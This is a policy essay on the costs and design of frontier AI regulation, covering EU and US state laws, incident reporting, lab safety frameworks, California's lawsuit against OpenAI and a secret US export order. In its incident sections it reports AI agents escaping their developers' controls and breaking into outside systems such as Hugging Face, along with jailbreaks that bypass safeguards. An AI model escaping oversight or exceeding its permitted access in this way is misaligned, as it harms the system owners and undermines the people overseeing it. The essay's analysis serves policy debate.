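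But some of the firms at 49 may have more employees than they admit. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) found that a significant proportion deliberately understate their workforce. IPP's summary of the same work, *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees*, recommends better checks and warns against relying on cost estimates that assume every firm obeys the law. A firm that lies about its size avoids the rules without staying small, so the economy has lost less growth than the published figures imply, but workers have lost some protection they were legally entitled to.

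A threshold for frontier AI should distort growth much less than the French one. France has thousands of firms with about 50 employees, but few AI developers earn about $500 million. A fast-growing developer is also unlikely to stop growing to save $2 million. But it might well stop, or train a model with slightly less computing power than the law covers, to avoid a six-month wait for a licence. The French experience suggests that regulators should check the figures companies report, and that duties should increase in steps.

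### Estimates for the EU's AI Act

Many of the duties in the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The best-known estimates of the Act's cost date from 2021, when it was still a proposal.

*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (2021), which Andrea Renda and colleagues wrote for the European Commission, estimates compliance costs for a typical AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. Meeting the requirements on data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy would add about €29,000, or 17 per cent, if the company did none of this already. A company without a quality management system (set procedures for checking its own work) would also spend €193,000 to €330,000 to create one and about €71,000 a year to run it. The Commission allowed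 for work that companies do anyway and put the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 per system.

Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation put the costs much higher in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021). He estimated that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years, and that a business with €10 million in revenue could pay up to €400,000 to make one high-risk system comply and lose 40 per cent of its profit. The Center is part of a think tank partly funded by large technology companies.

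Both used largely the same underlying figures, so the gap comes from how they applied them:

- Mueller's total applies the 17 per cent to AI spending in general. The Commission expected only 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems to count as high-risk. If a tenth do, €31 billion becomes about €3 billion.
- The €400,000 is roughly the highest price of a new quality management system plus its first year of upkeep. A company that already has such a system, as makers of medical devices do, would not pay this. Even a company that had to build one would pay only about €71,000 in the second year, or 7 per cent of the same profit.

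Renda's team made similar points in reply. Mueller's figure for a single firm is still useful as a worst case, because an average can hide a small company that the law would ruin.

Companies may also disagree with the Commission about which systems are high-risk. In 2022, the German initiative appliedAI surveyed 113 European AI start-ups, and a third expected their own products to count as high-risk. Sixteen per cent were considering giving up AI or leaving the EU. These are expectations from firms that chose to respond before the text was final. A count of the firms that actually left would be more informative. The two estimates from 2021 are also of little use for frontier models, because the EU added its rules for general-purpose models later.

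The Act already gives small firms some relief, including simpler paperwork and priority access to regulatory sandboxes. It also sets lower maximum fines for them. The maximum for breaking the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. A small firm with €10 million in revenue therefore faces a maximum fine of €300,000 instead of €15 million.

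In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would extend several of these concessions to companies with up to about 750 employees. The amendment took effect in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The delay helps large and small companies, but it may help small ones more, because the technical standards for compliance were late and a small firm can't afford many hours of legal advice on how to comply without them.

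### Do large labs want rules that hurt small ones?

The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries often seek regulation and get it designed for their own benefit. One of his examples was occupational licensing, which lets existing members of an occupation keep newcomers out. Under this theory, a large lab has a clear motive to support a rule that costs it $2 million a year if the rule removes a rival whose customers bring in $10 million in profit.

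Large companies that gain from a rule may not have wanted it. Google and Facebook gained market share when the GDPR took effect, yet large American technology companies had lobbied hard to weaken it. Large European companies were unhappy with it too. *It may be a pain in the backside but* (2021), a study of the law's effect on business, describes a 2015 paper by an economist in the regulatory office of Orange, the French phone company, who argued that the law's costs might cancel out its efficiency gains.

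Large AI companies have both asked for rules and fought them. Broughel's *Rules for Robots*, a 2023 paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, notes that Microsoft published a five-point plan for regulating AI. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, but eight days later he said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. He soon took the remark back. *Time* reported that OpenAI had told European officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system.

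California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, was a more direct test of the theory that large companies want rules in order to hurt small rivals. It would have required safety plans and shutdown controls for models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have exempted nearly all small developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed it. A company that wanted to hurt small rivals would have had little reason to support this bill, so the opposition of three large companies fits the theory. It also fits the simpler explanation that companies dislike rules that bind them.

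The theory also predicts that large labs will resist exemptions for small firms, but Altman told the Senate that new rules should not slow down small start-ups or open-source developers, and Anthropic supported SB 53, which has lighter duties for smaller companies. In July 2026, 77 companies, investors and foundations signed a letter defending open-weight models, which many small firms build on. *Cohere joins Silicon Valley’s defence of open AI models* (Hemmadi, 2026) lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the signatories. This evidence is incomplete, however, because a leading lab has more to fear from a well-funded company just behind it than from a ten-person start-up, and exemptions for small firms don't protect the well-funded company.

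Lobbying records can't show whether AI companies support or oppose regulation. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on lobbying the federal government in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Companies list the bills and subjects they lobbied on but don't have to disclose which side they took. Campaign money is easier to interpret. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In early 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stricter rules. On these figures, most of the industry's campaign money has gone to supporting lighter regulation.

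On this record, large AI companies seem to accept rules in general and then try to shape or stop particular ones. There is little evidence that, as a group, they want rules to keep small companies out. Their approach can still end in regulatory capture, because the firms with the most lobbyists have the most influence over details few voters will hear about, such as which test counts.

### Cohere's objection to joint standards

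The suspicion of capture is better founded when the largest labs write the standards themselves. Ingham reports that Amodei, in his September essay, wanted a waiver of competition law for the talks and wrote that officials did not need to take part. Aidan Gomez replied the next day in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* that AI needs guardrails and that the dispute is over "who writes them". He argued that a few dominant companies should not both set the rules for everyone and decide how fast the technology advances.

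Gomez gave two precedents. In 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three credit-rating firms without publishing criteria for how others could qualify. Bond issuers paid these firms to rate their bonds. Twenty-five years later there were still only three recognised firms, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. In 1985, European carmakers won an exemption from competition law after arguing that cars were so complex and safety-critical that manufacturers should control who sold and serviced them.

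The rating agencies are a good warning about Amodei's outside evaluators. If the government recognised only two or three evaluators and the labs paid them, the evaluators would have reasons to be lenient and no new competitors to expose them. But a regulator created the barrier to new rating agencies, so the example counts equally against a badly designed licensing system. Publishing the criteria and letting any qualified evaluator apply would remove much of the danger. The car exemption is a weaker comparison because it concerned dealers and garages rather than how safe a car had to be.

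Whether a slowdown by the leading labs would hurt Cohere is less clear. When OPEC cuts production, oil producers outside the group sell at a higher price. Cohere would similarly have time to catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. But Cohere would suffer if the standards became binding on everyone, or if customers began to treat them as the mark of a safe product. Gomez's argument is therefore strongest against standards that outsiders must follow but had no part in writing.

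Other critics doubt that the labs need a waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond safety talks. One position put forward for debate in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) is that existing law can distinguish genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation on safety from a cartel. If that is right, labs could agree on how to test for weapons knowledge without a waiver, and would need one mainly to agree on the pace of development.

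The labs have some reason to worry about antitrust law. Four consumers have filed an antitrust suit against four of them, and Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' own public statements. These include Amodei's statement that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one.

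A cartel also needs most of the industry to join, and *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* (Hoffman, 2026) points out that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg does not want to. The idea of cooperation did not come only from the labs. Eight days before Amodei's essay, the signatories of a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier labs to negotiate a common limit on their pace that third parties could verify. The signatories did not regard this limit as a replacement for government action.

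The boiler code of 1914 was a middle way, since manufacturers did not write it alone and elected legislatures decided whether to make it law. An AI standard written and adopted the same way would address most of Gomez's complaint, though it would take longer than a private agreement among four companies.

### Making rules cheaper for small firms

Small firms sometimes want rules. The Logic reports that the Council of Canadian Innovators, which represents Canadian technology companies, asked the government to recognise standards set by the industry and to issue regulations quickly once Parliament passed a proposed AI bill. The bill never passed. A small company that doesn't know what the law will require can find it harder to raise money than one that knows what compliance will cost.

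Shared standards can also spare firms from repeating the same work. Suppose 50 small companies build products on one model and each spends $200,000 testing it for dangerous knowledge, for a total of $10 million. If the model's developer pays $1 million for one thorough test and publishes the result, the 50 companies need to test only what they have added. This favors placing the duty to test on the frontier lab. Huang's advice to regulate products and leave the technology alone would put more of the burden on the many small firms that make them.

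Rules may also help a small firm win customers. A bank may trust Google without much checking, but an unknown supplier has to show that it can be trusted. When Cohere (2025) signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, it described signing as a commitment to its European customers as well as to governments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published safety policies, including Cohere and Magic, a small company that builds coding models. These companies evidently thought a policy was worth having, though writing one costs much less than carrying it out.

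In 2018, however, customers worried about a new law turned to the biggest web vendors. They had no easy way to check whether a small vendor complied. A certificate from an independent tester might have reassured them, if small vendors could afford the test and customers trusted it. For AI, a government could pay for small firms' tests, much as Congress paid for steamboat inspections after 1852. Testing 100 firms once a year at $200,000 per test would cost taxpayers $20 million annually.

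## AI rules in operation: disclosure laws and American release controls

Studies of what AI rules might cost have had to draw on privacy and labour law because, until recently, almost no rules applied specifically to frontier models. Disclosure laws and American release controls now do. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union let companies choose which models to release, but require them to disclose how they manage risk and to report serious incidents. The American federal government has no comparable law, but in June 2026 it sent Anthropic an unpublished order that led the company to switch off two of its models for everyone.

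### What the state laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. Its heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act use the same two thresholds, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' comparison of the three acts, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

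A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, what it does about them before release and how it protects a model's weights from theft. Before each release, every developer the law covers must publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses, and a large developer must add a summary of its risk assessment. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state and may not punish employees who reveal dangers.

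The laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must have contributed by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, audits and fines:

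| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for registration, January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Time allowed to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

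All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

New York's law originally differed from California's in its definitions, duties and penalties. IAPP's *The new frontier* explains that an amendment signed in March 2026 brought the two into line. Developers are therefore spared separate compliance programmes, but comparing the states will reveal little about which rules work best. No comparison is possible yet in any case, because only California's law has been fully in force, and only for eleven months.

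Illinois made the largest addition when its governor signed the act in early July 2026, making it the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can read the developer's unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid notes and copies. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days.

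These terms are better than those of the 1838 steamboat law, under which inspectors earned their living from fees on the boats they approved. But an Illinois developer will still choose and pay its auditor, and Latham & Watkins expects few candidates at first. Accountants know little about frontier models, while many AI safety researchers have never done a formal audit or are not independent enough. The audit also examines whether the developer obeyed the act, which largely means whether it followed its own framework, so a company could pass by following a weak one.

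### Why legislators chose disclosure

Supporters of these laws accept that legislators know too little to write detailed technical rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, harm may occur before they act. SB 53 is supposed to produce the missing evidence. The companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose them, and the state checks the disclosures.

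AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion from a free-market position, calling compulsory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Support also comes from Brookings, a very different institution, whose *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary promises into public accountability.

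The checking requires people who understand frontier models, and the labs want to hire the same people. By the time the Carnegie study appeared in November 2026, one of its writers had moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Another writer had moved to Anthropic, and one of the study's advisers had moved to OpenAI. These moves are too few to show a trend, but they illustrate how a regulator could lose its experts to the firms it regulates.

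### Europe's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on providers of models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These duties have no revenue threshold, so they could apply to a lab that had raised billions of dollars but earned nothing, once it offered a model in Europe.

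The developers of these models must test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. One way they can demonstrate compliance is to sign the voluntary code of practice, as Cohere did. Signatories must give the AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria, whereas California mostly lets companies decide what their frameworks contain.

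The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

A large fine deters a company only if the company knows what the law requires. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American and foreign rules, finds that governments still disagree about key definitions and whom the rules should cover. The definition of an incident mattered most in 2026.

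### The attack that fell below the reporting threshold

California concluded that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury.
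- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and no published account puts the damage close to $1 billion. The fourth kind comes closest, since OpenAI's agents got around its controls, but exploiting a flaw in a server is not obviously deception. The law therefore did not require a report of the best-known example of loss of control, although it was designed to produce evidence about the problem.

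A lower reporting threshold might have helped before the attack as well as after it. OpenAI's staff discovered on 27 June that agents were probing the network. If OpenAI had had to report this, the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois would have fallen on 30 June, eleven days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, when the attack was already under way.

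A report alone would not have stopped the test, because an official would have had to understand it and respond within days. But someone at OpenAI would have had to write it, which might have alerted the leaders who dealt with the server's failure in July to the June findings.

Europe has a similar problem. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes two further incidents in 2026: one in May at RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and one in June at an Australian government health portal. OpenAI did not report the first to the AI Office and has not said whether it reported the second. The institute thinks the unclear scope of the reporting duty may be part of the reason. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A break-in that exposes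 data may produce none of these, even if it shows that a lab has lost control of its agents.

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wanted the law "amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, told Pho that the governor should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required developers to report incidents that increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting without a user's request, so it might well have covered the attack.

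If the threshold were too low, the agency would receive mostly irrelevant reports. Hardly any of the millions of suspicious records in Anthropic's own search mattered. A simpler rule would require a report whenever a model enters a computer outside the developer's control without permission, even if it does no damage. That rule would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, the four break-ins by Claude and the three websites that Gemini entered, and a developer could apply it without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

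### Safety frameworks that companies write themselves

SB 53 requires companies to keep their safety commitments but lets them decide what to commit to. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The researchers work for SaferAI, an organisation that studies how AI companies manage risk. They derived 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion. A firm commitment scored more than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One or two researchers gave the first scores, and two others checked them for consistency.

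Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33. Google DeepMind scored 20 per cent and Nvidia 16, while Cohere came last with 8. The median score was 18. The researchers also calculated the score of an imaginary company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Middle score | Best company | Copying the best of all twelve |
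|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The companies did worst on analysing risks. None scored above 25 per cent for stating how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without defining them. Nobody can check a promise to keep risk "acceptable" the way an inspector can check an aircraft against its stated failure rate.

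Most companies scored close to zero on searching for dangers they had not already listed. Their plans for a loss of control mostly described research they hoped to do, rather than safeguards they would use. Seven of the twelve companies did not mention an internal audit. Several measured risk against what their competitors had already released, which could let the whole industry lower its standards.

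These scores measure what companies wrote, so a lab with good practices and a short document would score badly. A company can also fail to do what it wrote. xAI promised in its framework to share its test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report. Stelling and colleagues did not judge whether the measures would work, and they graded a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced.

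The order of the companies is the least reliable result. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind, but another grader, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Some low marks reflect a real disagreement. Cohere, for example, says it leaves out the danger of models acting autonomously because it considers the research on it immature. The gaps that nearly all the companies share are harder to explain away.

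The last column is useful to anyone who wants binding standards, because a state could require only commitments that some lab has already made and still ask for about three times as much as the typical framework offers. A lab could hardly object that such commitments are impossible to write, though it might fairly object that they are harder to carry out than to write. The difference is largest in governance, where labs could copy precedents from other industries, such as a senior risk officer with no responsibility for sales.

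### An accusation against OpenAI

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that watches AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the evidence. In May OpenAI had published a framework promising to place each new model in one of three tiers for each of four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing tiers for any of them.

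OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its own older framework, which rated Astra's hacking ability "critical", the highest level. That framework did not assess loss of control, the danger that the attack on Hugging Face had just illustrated, although a missing tier doesn't prove that a model was unsafe.

The law helped here, because without a published promise, an outside group could not have compared OpenAI's conduct with its commitments. But three violations would cost the company at most $3 million. The case also gives other companies a reason to promise less. If OpenAI had written that it "may assign tiers where appropriate", the Midas Project would have had no complaint. Stelling and colleagues found plenty of language like this before SB 53 took effect, and a penalty for broken promises will make it more attractive unless the state also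 sets minimum requirements for a framework's contents.

### California's lawsuit

When California did sue OpenAI, it relied on much older laws. At the end of September, it served the company with a subpoena as part of a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, accusing it of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. A public nuisance is something that endangers or obstructs the community, such as a factory that pollutes a river, and a court can order whoever causes it to stop.

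The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about how closely it supervised its experiments. OpenAI confirms part of this in its account of the attack, where it admits that it had monitors it did not run on these tests.

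The complaint also states that OpenAI had told the attorney general's office of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing. The public doesn't know what happened in most of these cases, so some may have been minor. But the count is far higher than anything OpenAI or anyone else had described publicly, and it emerged from an investigation rather than from a report under SB 53. The state says it still lacks the details. It accuses the company of answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

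According to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. The company said it had worked constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so.

Huang told Klein that existing laws were enough if governments applied them, and this suit is the best evidence for his view. Bonta argued similarly that the same law applies whether a company makes a car or a toy. Bonta did not need a licensing agency, or even SB 53, to challenge a test that went wrong before any release.

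But the state filed its suit four months after the attack, and the court has not ruled. If California wins, a judge will have to decide what safeguards OpenAI must use in its experiments without an accepted standard. The dispute over evidence also shows how little a regulator can learn from outside the company. An embedded evaluator, or an authority that could refuse a licence, would not have to rely on subpoenas.

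### The order of 12 June

The Trump administration began 2026 opposed to most regulation of AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, recalls that for months the administration dismissed national security concerns about AI and tried to override state safety laws. Its attitude changed after April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which was unusually skilled at hacking.

At the start of June the president signed an executive order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It set up a voluntary process for the government to review new frontier models and stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that OpenAI published its own plan for federal regulation the day after the signing.

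Less than two weeks later, on 12 June, Anthropic announced that it was disabling two advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users. The government had ordered it to suspend access for everyone who was not an American national. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that this included foreigners living in the United States. Customer accounts do not usually show citizenship, so Anthropic could hardly obey without cutting off Americans too.

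The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Anthropic said the order cited national security and that officials were worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safeguards. The company objected that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

The second half of that objection is plausible. The UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, so if a jailbreak were enough to justify a shutdown, every leading model would have to be shut down. Outsiders cannot judge whether these particular weaknesses were minor, because neither side published the details. A bypass that took an expert weeks to find would be much less worrying than one an amateur could copy from a website.

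According to Just Security, the order was probably issued under a 2018 export control law. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence for activities that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department often sends such letters to chipmakers that sell to China, but it had never before used one to cut off every foreigner from a product that had needed no licence.

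Some observers also wondered whether the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had declared a supply-chain risk in February. If the weaknesses were as common as Anthropic said, the government had no obvious safety reason to act against one company alone. The order could still have been justified, but because it was secret, neither its critics nor its defenders can prove their case.

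The government allowed a partial release on 26 June and lifted the order at the end of the month. The models had been unavailable to everyone for two weeks.

### What the two sides can learn from the shutdown

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, described the result as an informal licensing regime. (He is the adviser to the Carnegie study who later joined OpenAI.) If Just Security is right about the legal basis, the licence itself was formal, because Anthropic needed the Commerce Department's permission to serve foreign users. The regime was informal in that it lacked the usual rules for granting a licence: the government announced no test for the models to pass, no deadline for its own decision and no procedure for an appeal.

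Opponents of licensing can reasonably treat this as a warning. Officials disclaimed the power to license models, then used an old law to similar effect within a fortnight. The intervention was extraordinary in all three respects by Kapoor and Narayanan's standard, because the government acted before any known harm, restricted the maker of a tool rather than a person who had misused it, and did so without public rules or debate. An agency with permanent power over every release could do the same more often, and could favour companies it liked.

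Supporters of licensing can reply that the power already existed and that the lack of a licensing law did not restrain it. In their view, a law with published criteria would have protected Anthropic as well as the public. The FDA's old 180-day limit gave drug companies some similar protection. Even the proposed AI Kill Switch Act lists the incidents that would justify an emergency order and would let the company challenge the order.

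The episode also partly rebuts the complaint that nobody could enforce a licence, because Anthropic switched off both models even though it disagreed with the order. But the order would have been useless against an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, so the harder half of the enforcement problem remains unsolved.

Huang's side can point out that the trouble began when a safeguard failed. A company that loses two weeks of sales over a jailbreak has a strong reason to build better classifiers, even if the jailbreak's victims would never have been its customers. But Anthropic could not know how much better the classifiers had to be. A standard might require, for example, that a team of experts fail to find a universal jailbreak in 40 hours, or that the developer fix any such jailbreak within three days of learning about it. (These numbers are invented.) A developer could test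 its model against such a rule before release, and an official could not order a shutdown merely because some jailbreak existed.

Without a rule of this kind, an outsider could not tell whether the order was lifted because Anthropic had fixed a serious flaw or because the government had decided that the flaw had never been serious. Passengers learned just as little from certificates issued under the steamboat law of 1838.

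The order may also have made companies less willing to look for weaknesses. Anthropic pays outsiders to attack its classifiers and publishes much of what they find. If a reported bypass can take a product off the market, a cautious manager may prefer fewer reports. Aviation regulators depend on airlines to report problems promptly, and airlines would be less willing to do that if any report might ground their fleet without explanation. A published standard would reduce this fear by distinguishing flaws that require a shutdown from flaws that a company can repair while the model stays on sale.

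Just Security asked the Commerce Department to explain the threat, the steps that would remove it and whether other models had the same weaknesses. It added that, without broader safety rules, the department might have to issue more private orders. The most important lesson for people who want government to stay out of AI is that, without such rules, officials who fear a catastrophe will use whatever powers they have, including an export-control law that Congress wrote for other purposes and that is poorly suited to judging a language model.

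### The unpublished review framework

The administration finished the framework for its voluntary reviews in August 2026 but did not publish it, though it gave selected large firms a preview. The framework reportedly exempts some open-weight models. A coalition then asked the administration in a letter to release it.

Voluntary review could supply some of what was missing in June, because federal evaluators testing a model before its release might find a bypass while the developer could still repair it quietly. But a company takes a risk when it volunteers for a review whose rules it has not seen, and after June it may not feel free to refuse.

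The preview gives the selected firms an advantage because they can design their tests and safeguards to fit what they have seen. Gomez saw the same danger with credit-rating firms, where a regulator recognised some firms without publishing criteria for others. Hospitals and banks might likewise come to expect a federal review, and a small developer that wants to sell to them might have no way to learn what passing one involves.

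The reported exemption would be sensible for small open models that can do little harm, since reviewing them would waste the evaluators' time. It would be dangerous if it also covered highly capable open models, which need review before release more than any other kind because their developers can't withdraw them once they are released.

The government has one good reason to keep parts of the framework secret. If it published the exact test questions, developers could train their models to answer them correctly, and attackers could learn which dangers the evaluators had missed. The administration could still publish which models it reviews, what dangers it tests for, what result would concern it and how long a review takes.

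Congress could replace both the private orders and the unpublished framework with a statute. Bullock calls the draft Great American AI Act the "best federal frontier AI safety framework yet proposed", but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. OpenAI's plan would instead build federal law from recent and pending state laws, an approach Khan describes as "reverse federalism". If Congress copied California's definition of a critical incident, an attack like the one on Hugging Face could go unreported in every state. Illinois's act allows for either kind of federal law by letting developers meet federal requirements instead of the state's, if the state judges them substantially equivalent. Federal guidance can also qualify, but an unpublished framework would be hard to compare with the state's requirements.
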